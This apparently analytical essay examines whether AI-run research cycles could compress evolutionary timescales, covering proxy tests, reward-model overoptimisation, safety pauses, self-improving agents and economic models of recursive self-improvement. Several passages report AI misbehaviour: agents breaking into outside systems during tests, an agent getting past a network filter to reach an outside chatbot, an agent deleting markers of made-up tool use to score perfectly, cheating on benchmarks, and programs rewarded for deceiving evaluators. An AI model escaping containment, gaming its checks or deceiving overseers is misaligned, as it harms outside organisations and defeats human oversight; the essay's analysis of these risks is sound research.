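Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is false, and the mismatch probably does not invalidate the result. In November, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that Hansen thought the Lean code did contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI thought its models might have produced two distinct proofs. So the theorem is very likely true, though mathematicians have not finished checking the paper meant to explain it. Formal acceptance will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a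 million-dollar prize that OpenAI says it won't claim, requires publication in an approved outlet and then at least two years of scrutiny.

Later results have followed a similar pattern. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that independent mathematicians had run it through several proof-checkers by the next day. The article concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had bugs, but this overlooks whether the code states the right problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported on 25 November that no outsider had yet announced checking that. Alpöge and Tristan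 Buckmaster had also released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, with no outside force, but part of the numerical evidence it depends on was still missing.

The one good measurement of how long this human check takes comes from OpenAI's result about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed on 10 November that the Lean code matched the problem. The committee also said it did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

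Suppose human checking of the Navier–Stokes result had taken the same 15 days. Search, formal checking and human checking would then have taken 465 hours in total, 77 per cent of it human checking. Instant search and formal checking would have made the whole process only 1.29 times faster. The agents didn't have to wait for people before starting on the next problem, but any work they built on a wrongly stated theorem would have rested on a mistake.

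### When the score is misleading

Engineers often replace a slow test with a faster one that they hope will give similar results. AI developers, for example, try ideas on small models before spending months on a large one. Even a poor substitute can be worth using. Suppose a full-scale test takes 30 days and a small-scale test takes one day, but the small test's results have a correlation of only 0.3 with full-scale quality, where 1 is a perfect match. Choosing the best of 100 candidates improves quality by 2.51 standard deviations with the full test and only 0.75 with the small one. But 30 successive rounds of small tests take as long as one full test and improve quality by about 23 standard deviations, nine times as much.

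This calculation assumes that the correlation stays the same, but selection tends to weaken it. If the small test always favours a trick that works only in small models, every cycle selects for the trick again. Repeating the test averages out random errors but not this bias. Lo and Zhao prove in a simple model that more search then reaches the wrong goal faster.

Anthropic ran into the problem of scale in April 2026, when a result from its AI agents did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents were studying whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in a total of 800 agent-hours. Most of the agents' apparent lead may be real, but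 forecasts should not assume the full 97 per cent.

In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with more irregular beats were more likely to die. Irregular beats could be measured quickly, and the drugs did reduce them. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took the placebo.

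Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, also become less useful as models improve. On SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real software bugs, scores went from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Once every candidate scores near the maximum, the scores give little basis for choosing between them. The remaining differences may also come from errors in the test. When OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a curated version, it found that at least 59 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A developer who selected models by their scores on those problems would have favoured the ones that matched the faults.

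The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated. Anthropic estimates that this measure doubles about every four months, so the 24-fold difference equals about 18 months of progress. METR had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

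A measurement this uncertain can't distinguish steady progress from a sudden leap or a stall, so it is a poor basis for calculating a compression factor.

### Safety checks

A developer also has to find out whether a new version is safe to run, which takes time even if it performs well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's statement *Path to Astra*.

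Anthropic's models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, the company said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A further pause followed in September, after an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training on the 20th and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

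A two-week pause adds only 11 per cent to the cycle of a laboratory that releases a model every four months. With cycles of 31 hours, the same pause lasts as long as about 11 cycles. If every new version needed a two-week safety check before anyone could build on it, a developer could complete at most 26 cycles a year, and the 280 cycles in the earlier example would take almost 11 years.

Developers could reasonably skip the full check for small changes, or run it while other work continues. But checking a model only before its release would have been too late to prevent the July break-in, which happened during a test, or the September one, which happened during training. More capable models may also be harder to test safely, so cycles could get longer as designs improve. Developers can choose to accept more risk, so this limit is partly a matter of policy.

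### Faster tests

AI can speed up testing too. For example, a machine translated a proof into Lean in hours, a task that would have taken people decades of combined work. Simulations can speed up some physical experiments, as Cully and colleagues showed with walking robots. Learned evaluators, AI models trained to predict a test's result or a person's judgement, could speed up the testing of things that nobody knows how to simulate.

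Even a mediocre evaluator is valuable as a filter. Suppose a team has 10,000 candidates but can run only 100 real tests. It uses an evaluator whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality to pick the 100 most promising candidates, then tests those. If quality is normally distributed, the best of those 100 will be about 3.5 standard deviations above the original average. Without the filter, the team would need about 3,000 real tests to do as well. The team still bases its final choice on the real tests, which limits the harm from the evaluator's mistakes. The ESM3 researchers narrowed down their candidate proteins in much the same way.

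The filter raises the gain per cycle but doesn't shorten the cycle, because the team still waits for the real test. To save that time, the team would have to trust the evaluator and skip the real test.

Current automated evaluators don't seem good enough to replace human reviewers in general. Claude now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this automated review would have caught roughly a third of them. That is impressive, because skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But a company that replaced its human reviewers on this evidence would still take a considerable risk, since the figure doesn't show how many other bugs people catch and Claude misses.

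Selecting hard on a learned evaluator's score also makes it less reliable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used one large evaluator as a stand-in for human judgement, trained others to imitate it, and then picked the best of n pieces of text according to the imitators. The real gain followed the formula

gain = d (α − β d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

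Here α reflects how useful the evaluator is at first, and β how quickly its errors erode that usefulness. The gain rises to a peak at d = α / 2β and then falls, even though the evaluator's score keeps rising. If the peak comes at 100 candidates, choosing from 10,000 loses about a quarter of the peak gain.

Larger evaluators and more training data improved the results in those experiments, so better technology should help. But an evaluator learns from designs that have already been tested, and is likely to be least reliable on designs very different from them. A team that wants each cycle to equal thousands of generations would have to make changes that large every time, and would often have to go back to the slow test to find out whether they worked.

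## Inheritance: passing learned improvements to the next version

A change that passes its test saves time only if the next version starts with it. Animals pass on their genes but not the skills they learn, so each generation has to relearn most of those skills. Developers can copy what one AI system has learned directly into another, which is half of Farmer and Belin's argument for rapid artificial evolution. Lo and Zhao have since used a simple mathematical model to work out how many generations this copying could save.

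### Why genes don't record what an animal learns

When a rat learns its way through a maze, connections between its brain cells change. The DNA in its eggs or sperm stays the same, because nothing carries what the rat learned from its brain to those cells. Biologists call this separation the Weismann barrier. A genome is also far too small to record a brain's connections. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, which can hold 6 billion bits, while a human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing a single bit about each connection would take more than 10,000 genomes.

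Some bacteria can pass on one kind of learned improvement. When they survive a virus, they can store a piece of its DNA in their own genome, and their descendants use it to recognise the virus. This system is CRISPR, better known as the basis of a gene-editing tool. Koonin (2019), in *CRISPR*, calls it "(quasi)Lamarckian". Critics objected that Lamarck's theory implies evolution has a purpose. Koonin replied that CRISPR arose through ordinary selection and works by directing mutations to particular places in the genome. It stores only pieces of foreign DNA, so a bacterium can't use it to pass on a better way of finding food.

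Inheriting acquired changes isn't much use unless the changes tend to be helpful. Juergen Brosius made this point in his review of *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* (Koonin and Wolf, 2009), published alongside the paper. In the earliest life, a single RNA molecule may have served as both genes and body, so it could pass on changes it had acquired, but almost certainly nothing pushed those changes in a useful direction.

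Learning can also help evolution when offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. If a learned behaviour helps animals survive, selection favours genes that make it easier to learn, which *Instrumental succession* describes as the Baldwin effect. In 1987 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated organisms that needed 20 correct genetic settings, a result that only one of about a million combinations gave. Some genes left their setting open, and an organism could guess those settings up to 1,000 times during its life. One with ten settings correct and ten open had a 62 per cent chance of finding the correct combination. Selection could therefore favour organisms born with only half the correct settings. But their offspring inherited the open genes without the successful guesses, so they had to guess again.

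### What developers can copy

A neural network's learned abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A file of 100 billion weights is about 200 gigabytes, and a fast data-centre connection can copy it in under three minutes. The copy can do everything the original could. Rainey (2023) observes in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that an AI device needs only this kind of copying to reproduce.

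But weights generally work only in the network design they were trained in, so a developer who changes the design substantially usually has to train new ones. The new model can learn from the old one's outputs and read the code and notes it left behind, but retraining takes time and may lose some abilities. Large redesigns therefore inherit less than small modifications, which can keep nearly everything. This is a difficulty for a timetable with only a few cycles, because such a timetable depends on large redesigns.

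Inherited learning can still help when the design changes. Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated robots and let each robot improve its controller by learning. Newborn robots were fitter when they inherited what their parents had learned than when they didn't, because their controllers suited their bodies better.

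*Instrumental succession* also compares the first stage of training a language model to Lamarckian inheritance, because the words and phrases that people often use become part of the model. This learning passes from people to AI, so the comparison is another description of the head start AI gets from human text. It doesn't show how well one AI system can pass its own discoveries to the next.

### Lo and Zhao's three kinds of evolution

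In Lo and Zhao's model, every individual makes one of two choices, and conditions in that generation determine which choice succeeds. Individuals whose choice succeeds have a fixed number of offspring, and the rest have none. Everyone faces the same conditions, so a family line whose members all make the same choice dies out the first time that choice fails. If one choice succeeds in 60 per cent of generations, a line grows fastest in the long run when 60 per cent of its members make that choice.

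A line with any other mix grows more slowly. Lo and Zhao call the shortfall its growth regret:

regret = p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

where p is the probability that the first choice succeeds and f is the share of the line that makes it. Regret is zero when f equals p. Close to that point it grows with the square of the distance, so a line that halves its distance from the best mix cuts its regret to about a quarter.

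Then the environment changes. In their main example, p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a line with the new best mix, and everyone else belongs to a line with the old one. The old line's regret, Δ, is 0.081, which means that the adapted line grows about 8 per cent faster per generation. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- Under Darwinian evolution, neither line changes its behaviour. The population adapts only because the adapted line outgrows the other.
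- Under Lamarckian evolution, members of the old line also learn. In each generation they close a fraction λ of the remaining gap and pass on the result.
- Under agent-directed evolution, members of the old line first generate n variants of their behaviour. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ. An outside evaluator picks the closest variant, and learning then continues from there.

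Natural selection operates in all three. The table uses λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and a single variant. Its times are averages over 200,000 simulated runs. The long-run rate is how fast the logarithm of regret eventually falls per generation.

| Kind of evolution | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Generations to cut regret to 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ | 0.16 | 125 | 145 | 160 |
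| Lamarckian | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.21 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2Gₙ(ρ) | 0.82 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |

Gₙ(ρ), the contribution from search, is the average of −ln(1 − ρU), where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1.

Lo and Zhao prove that the three rates rank in this order if λ > 1 − e^(−Δ). In the example the threshold is 0.078, so learning that closes 10 per cent of the gap is only slightly above it. Slow learning can be worse than selection alone. With λ = 0.01, Lamarckian evolution needs 223 generations to cut regret to 1 per cent, compared with 145 for Darwinian evolution.

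Darwinian evolution takes 145 generations and Lamarckian evolution takes 22, mostly because of how rare the adapted line is at the start. Their long-run rates are quite similar. In 60 per cent of generations, the ratio of adapted to other individuals rises by half, and in the remaining 40 per cent it falls by a third, which cancels one rise. The ratio therefore makes one net rise every five generations on average. Going from 1 in 10,000 to about nine in ten takes 29 net rises, or 145 generations.

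If one individual in ten were already adapted, the same calculation would give 60 generations, and agent-directed evolution would be about ten times faster than Darwinian evolution instead of 23 times. If no individuals were adapted at the start, a Darwinian population would never adapt, while the learners' adaptation time would barely change. So neither ratio is a general estimate of how much time inherited learning saves.

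### What more search adds

Generating more variants helps surprisingly little. When ρ = 0.5, no variant can close more than half of the gap, so even an unlimited number of them can't raise the long-run rate above

−2 ln(1 − λ) − 2 ln(1 − ρ) = 0.21 + 1.39 = 1.60

This is 1.94 times the rate with a single variant. Cutting regret to 1 per cent takes an average of 6.2 generations with one variant, 4.1 with five and about 3.7 with twenty. The average can never fall below three.

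The best case is ρ = 1, where a single variant can close almost the whole gap. Gₙ(1) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit, but slowly. With 10,000 variants per generation, the long-run rate is nine times the rate with one. Lo and Zhao give OpenAI's use of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem as an example of spending resources on more variants to gain speed.

A team that wants to reach a target with the fewest resources should try far fewer variants per generation. If each variant uses 5 per cent as many resources as a generation's learning, the best number is five per generation when ρ = 0.5 and nine when ρ = 1. For better learners, with λ = 0.6, these numbers fall to two and seven.

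The number of variants per generation that minimizes cost also maximizes speed if the team has to test variants one after another, because each extra variant makes the generation longer. If testing a variant takes as long as the learning step, one variant per generation is fastest when λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5. Adaptation is then about twice as fast as with learning alone, though it would appear almost four times as fast if measured in generations instead of time.

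### How much of the speed is built in

Every variant in the model moves towards the new optimum, so the agent never wastes a generation on a harmful change. Real designers often do, especially when parts of a design interact in ways they can't predict. If only one variant in ten helped and the evaluator rejected the rest, the long-run rate with one variant per generation would fall from 0.82 to 0.27, which isn't much better than the 0.21 from learning alone.

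The Darwinian population has the opposite problem. Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, so no member of the old line can produce a better-adapted child. Real populations could also adapt through new mutations, which would matter particularly when the adapted line starts out very rare.

The values of λ, ρ and n also stay fixed, so each generation closes the same share of the remaining gap on average. If improvement gets harder as the gap narrows, the model is too optimistic. If better AI systems learn faster or search more effectively, it could be too pessimistic, a possibility Lo and Zhao leave to future research.

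Even with the right parameters, the model describes a population catching up with the best behaviour some of its members already have, and no member ever does better than the adapted line did at the start. This is closer to repeating evolution's work than to extending it.

A process that needs fewer generations can still take longer. An AI developer with a four-month cycle would take about two years to complete 6.2 generations, while Lenski's *E. coli*, at 6.6 generations a day, would complete 145 in 22 days. The model is useful for comparing the gain per cycle, but the length of a cycle has to come from other data.

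### Learning towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator has the wrong target. Search and learning move the agent towards that target as fast as they did towards the right one, so its measured performance keeps improving, but its true regret settles above zero. Generating more variants makes the regret reach that level sooner but doesn't lower it.

The damage depends on how wrong the evaluator's target is. If the target in the example is 0.55 instead of 0.60, the agent still eliminates 94 per cent of its original regret. If the target is 0.30, the agent ends up with more than twice the regret it started with. An approximate evaluator can therefore be worth using, but extra search makes a badly wrong one more dangerous. Lo and Zhao cite a real case in which an agent descended from the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by removing the markers that revealed its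 made-up tool use.

Natural selection eventually corrects the population in the model, because it depends on actual survival and not on the evaluator's score, but the correction can be very slow. With a target of 0.55, the adapted line's advantage is only about 0.5 per cent per generation, so it would take about 1,800 generations to grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population. The adapted line must also still exist, and a developer who keeps only the version with the highest score may have discarded it.

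### Why a faithful copy isn't enough

Lo and Zhao assume that there is always a better behaviour to move towards. Harris asks whether programs that design their own successors would keep improving at all. He represents the possible programs as a tree in which each program branches to the successors it might design, with a probability for each. He assumes that no path returns to an earlier program, which is reasonable because the number of possible programs that could fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

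Humans allocate the computing power but don't control what the programs design, so fitness can fall. Harris shows that giving every program some minimum chance, η, of producing a successor at least as good as itself provides only a weak guarantee. If fitness has an upper limit, its long-run average stays above η times the best reachable fitness, which is only 10 per cent of the best when η = 0.1. Fitness can also rise and fall forever, because even an exact copy of a good program may go on to design bad ones.

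His proof that limited fitness approaches its best reachable value therefore requires each program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which produces only copies of itself. Small differences in fitness then compound. If one locked line multiplies by 1.1 each generation and another by 1.0, the first outnumbers the second by nearly 14,000 to one after 100 generations.

If fitness has no upper limit, locked copies no longer guarantee that most programs are good. A new program may be so fit that its descendants outnumber all the earlier locked copies, even if most of those descendants are useless. With η = 0.1, close to 90 per cent of the population could have zero fitness at that point. Average fitness would still reach new highs from time to time, but Harris doesn't know whether it could also keep returning to low values.

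A test score out of 100 satisfies the requirement for an upper limit, but it stops measuring progress once programs reach 100. Harris's strongest guarantee therefore suits a process working towards a known standard better than open-ended improvement far beyond human ability.

His model also leaves out communication between programs and the merging of code from separate lines. Real developers can use both, and both could speed up improvement.

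### Judging a version by its descendants

Harris measures a program's long-run success with the lineage exponent. He averages the fitness of the program's descendants in each generation, then takes the geometric mean of those averages over a very long time. The result is the factor by which the lineage multiplies in a typical generation.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 0.5. Program B has a fitness of 1, and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After ten generations, one copy of A has on average about 0.006 descendants, and one copy of B has about 38. Their lineage exponents are 0.5 and 1.5, so B is the better choice despite its lower fitness.

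A descendant's lineage exponent can be lower than its ancestor's but not higher, because the ancestor's exponent already includes the best line of descent available to it. In one of Harris's examples, a program with a fitness of 1 has two possible successors, with fitness 0.5 and 1.5, and the size of the steps halves every generation. Descendants of the weaker successor can approach but never exceed a fitness of 1, however good their later steps are, while descendants of the stronger one can approach 2.

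Developers can't observe a lineage exponent in advance, but they can estimate it from descendants they have already tested. Wang and colleagues did something like this in 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that modify themselves. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), they found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. Their system therefore chooses which agent to modify next by the performance of a parent and all its descendants, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes it.

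*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compared the Huxley-Gödel Machine with a newer method on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. Each started with an agent that solved 50.8 per cent of the exercises, and each had 200 evaluations and 24 rounds of modification. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9 per cent and the newer method 93.2 per cent. Performance clearly depends on more than judging agents by their descendants. With so few modifications, most agents also have few descendants to judge them by, and waiting for more takes extra cycles.

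Harris shows that if human evaluators reward both real ability and success at deceiving them, and the two traits evolve independently and their contributions to fitness add up, a population with locked copies and limited fitness ends up maximising both. He suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the specific reward for deceiving people, though programs could still exploit flaws in the tests.

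All of this assumes that humans continue to allocate the computing power. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) discusses Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's distinction between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystems". In an ecosystem, a program's fitness would depend on how many resources it could get for its descendants, whether or not anyone wanted it to have them. Evolution might still be fast, but nobody would choose which abilities it improved. Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds for when an AI system has become capable of evolving, so that regulators can identify such settings before humans lose control of them.

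## Feedback: improved systems that do the improving

A program can inherit everything its predecessor learned and still be no better at designing the next version. Esvelt's phages completed 200 rounds of evolution in eight days, but the enzymes they evolved had no part in running the experiment, so a good result in one round didn't make the next more productive. Such a loop can be fast without accelerating, whereas Good's "intelligence explosion" requires a loop that accelerates because each new AI system is better at AI research than the one before.

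People call both kinds of loop "recursive self-improvement". According to METR (2026), some writers use the term for any feedback from AI systems to their own development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development without humans. AI already meets the loosest definition, but we can't infer from this whether progress will accelerate.

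### When a loop gets faster

Economists often assume that the pace of progress depends on how much research people are doing and how much they have already discovered. For AI software, leaving out a constant, this gives

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

- A is the efficiency of the software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much work.
- R is the amount of research effort.
- λ is how much extra effort helps. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about half, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
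- β is how quickly improvements become harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes the same effort 29 per cent less productive.

If a fixed number of humans do the research, R is constant and growth slows as A rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed supply of chips. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so R rises in step with A:

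growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, so researchers can estimate it from historical data.

Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 100 days.

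| | r = 0.8 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.75) | r = 1 | r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days for the 5th doubling | 152 | 100 | 76 |
| Days for the 10th doubling | 255 | 100 | 54 |
| Days for the 20th doubling | 721 | 100 | 27 |
| Total days for 10 doublings | 1,669 | 1,000 | 747 |
| Total days for 20 doublings | 6,389 | 2,000 | 1,120 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. With r = 1.2 they take about one year. Even with r = 0.8 they take less than five years, but the next thousandfold gain takes another 13 years.

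If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would be shorter than the last, and efficiency would become infinite after 1,493 days. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a 1960 model that fitted this kind of curve to world population and projected an infinite number of people by 2026. The curve had fitted well for much of the twentieth century.

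### Estimates of r

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. Chips kept doubling in capacity every two years only because companies greatly increased their research effort.

This is good evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Chips doubled about 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, so r was roughly 5. Progress held steady instead of accelerating because better chips did not increase the number of researchers. Other fields have done much worse. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

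The research nonprofit Forethought built an estimate for AI in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It started with image-recognition software, whose training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, and then made five adjustments.

| What the estimate takes into account | r |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition software | 1.4 |
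| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers can improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger computers arrive for researchers to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a measurement. The second assumes that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Using 1.7 throughout gives a final r of almost exactly 1, while using 2.5 gives about 1.5. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, which includes everything from a rapid slowdown to a strong acceleration.

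In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a similar quantity, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which makes the ratio about 1. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year, depending on the size of the model and which improvements count. If research effort tripled each year, those estimates would put the ratio between 0.4 and 2.1. This measure is just as uncertain as Forethought's r, though it isn't quite the same because it includes experiments as well as thinking.

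### How much time the forecasts save

Forethought's forecast begins when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Forethought assumes that the company's supply of chips then stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety reasons, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

In the model, software progress immediately speeds up by a factor between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. After that, progress accelerates while r is above 1 and slows down once r is below 1. r falls as software approaches a limit, which is 6 to 16 years away at recent rates of progress. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 and the acceleration ends after software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit.

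Forethought estimates about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress will fit into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years' worth will. It assumes that software and chips have each contributed half of recent AI progress, so three years of AI progress from software alone requires six years of software progress.

These chances depend little on feedback. If software progress kept its initial speed, with no later acceleration, slowdown or limit, Forethought's distribution for that speed would give a 60 per cent chance of three years' progress in one year, and a 17 per cent chance of ten years' progress. The full model gives 57 and 18 per cent. The later accelerations and slowdowns roughly cancel out in these totals, so the forecast mostly reflects the assumed initial speed.

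*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, argues that AI could produce a century of progress across technology as a whole in a few years if the research effort it can provide keeps growing at the current rate after matching that of all humans. It estimates that this effort grows about 25-fold a year, tenfold because models become cheaper to run and 2.5-fold because there are more chips, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. It expects smaller gains in fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics.

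These forecasts involve compressing years or decades of research, far less than evolutionary time. Ten years of progress in one year is a compression factor of 10, and a century in five years is a factor of 20. Compressing human evolution since the split from chimpanzees into one year would require a factor of 7 million.

AI research already compresses evolutionary timescales, and speeding it up could still compress them further. If AI research has recently progressed 100,000 times as fast as human evolution did, a tenfold speedup would raise that factor to a million. But nobody has measured the actual factor, because there is no agreed scale for comparing AI research with evolution.

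### Compute bottlenecks

In Forethought's scenario, 30 fast AI systems per researcher provide 900 times as much labour, but its median forecast is that software progress becomes only eight times faster. One reason is that the systems must share the same chips for their experiments. They could think of thousands of new training methods in a day and still have to wait months to find out which ones work.

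How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1. In its median case, research effort is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute, so 900 times the labour with the same compute gives 30 times the effort. The table shows how the result changes at lower elasticities, assuming labour and compute are equally important at the start.

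| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 900 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 times | unlimited |
| 0.8 | 8.2 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, AI could at most double the research effort without more chips. The loop would speed up briefly and then stall, even if r had seemed well above 1.

There is no good estimate of the elasticity. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. This shows that current research relies heavily on experiments, but not how well AI could do research with fewer of them.

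Interviews with AI researchers for the forecasting project AI 2027 suggest compute is a fairly mild bottleneck. The interviewees thought a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them by only 40 per cent. Automated researchers might also choose better experiments, run them on smaller models and catch bugs before they waste a training run. However, if 900 times as many workers share the same chips, each has 1/900 as much compute, a far larger cut than any the interviewees had experienced.

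Small experiments might also miss the most important improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others showing that algorithmic progress has mainly helped large models. If new algorithms help only in ever larger training runs, inventing more of them does little without more chips. But developers may have found such algorithms because they expected more chips and looked for ways to use them. With a fixed supply, they would look for other improvements.

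The supply of chips is also likely to grow, because better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on computing. This feedback loop is slower, since it requires manufacturing chips and building data centres. METR's note, by two of the paper's authors, says that the evidence for bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How strong the feedback is now

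Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI can already keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition is roughly

return to research × research gain per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1. They estimate from past models that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 index points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. Each point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

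Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, so the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. The true gain was probably smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one input to research.

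The conclusion is tentative, and fairly small changes in the inputs would reverse it. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent. The benefit of each point has probably also risen over time. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each was worth 19 per cent. Feedback could therefore have become self-sustaining recently even though the average since 2025 is too low.

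The acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost only halves, which is the same limit that Amdahl's law places on a design cycle. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also suggest that AI might accelerate in a narrow set of abilities, such as optimising code, that help with AI research but don't carry over to work that is harder to test. Those abilities would be narrower than the ones evolution produced in humans.

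In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong track record gave an 8 per cent chance.

### AI agents that rewrite AI agents

Researchers have built working feedback loops on a small scale. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and a newer system called AIDE², the underlying language model stays the same while the code around it changes. This code, called the harness, controls what input the model gets, what it tries next and how it checks its work.

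The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents edited their own code for 80 rounds, at a cost of roughly $22,000, and their best score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, progress slowed sooner, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at making further improvements. But one agent gamed a check, and OpenAI's later discovery of faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified makes it harder to say how much of the measured gain was real.

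Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues took more precautions against misleading scores in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent. The inner agent then tries to improve programs on a set of research tasks, with a fixed dollar budget for each task. It can see some test results, but the outer loop grades it on hidden data and keeps the rewrite only if the grade beats the previous best. Because every version has the same budget, a higher grade can't come from spending more.

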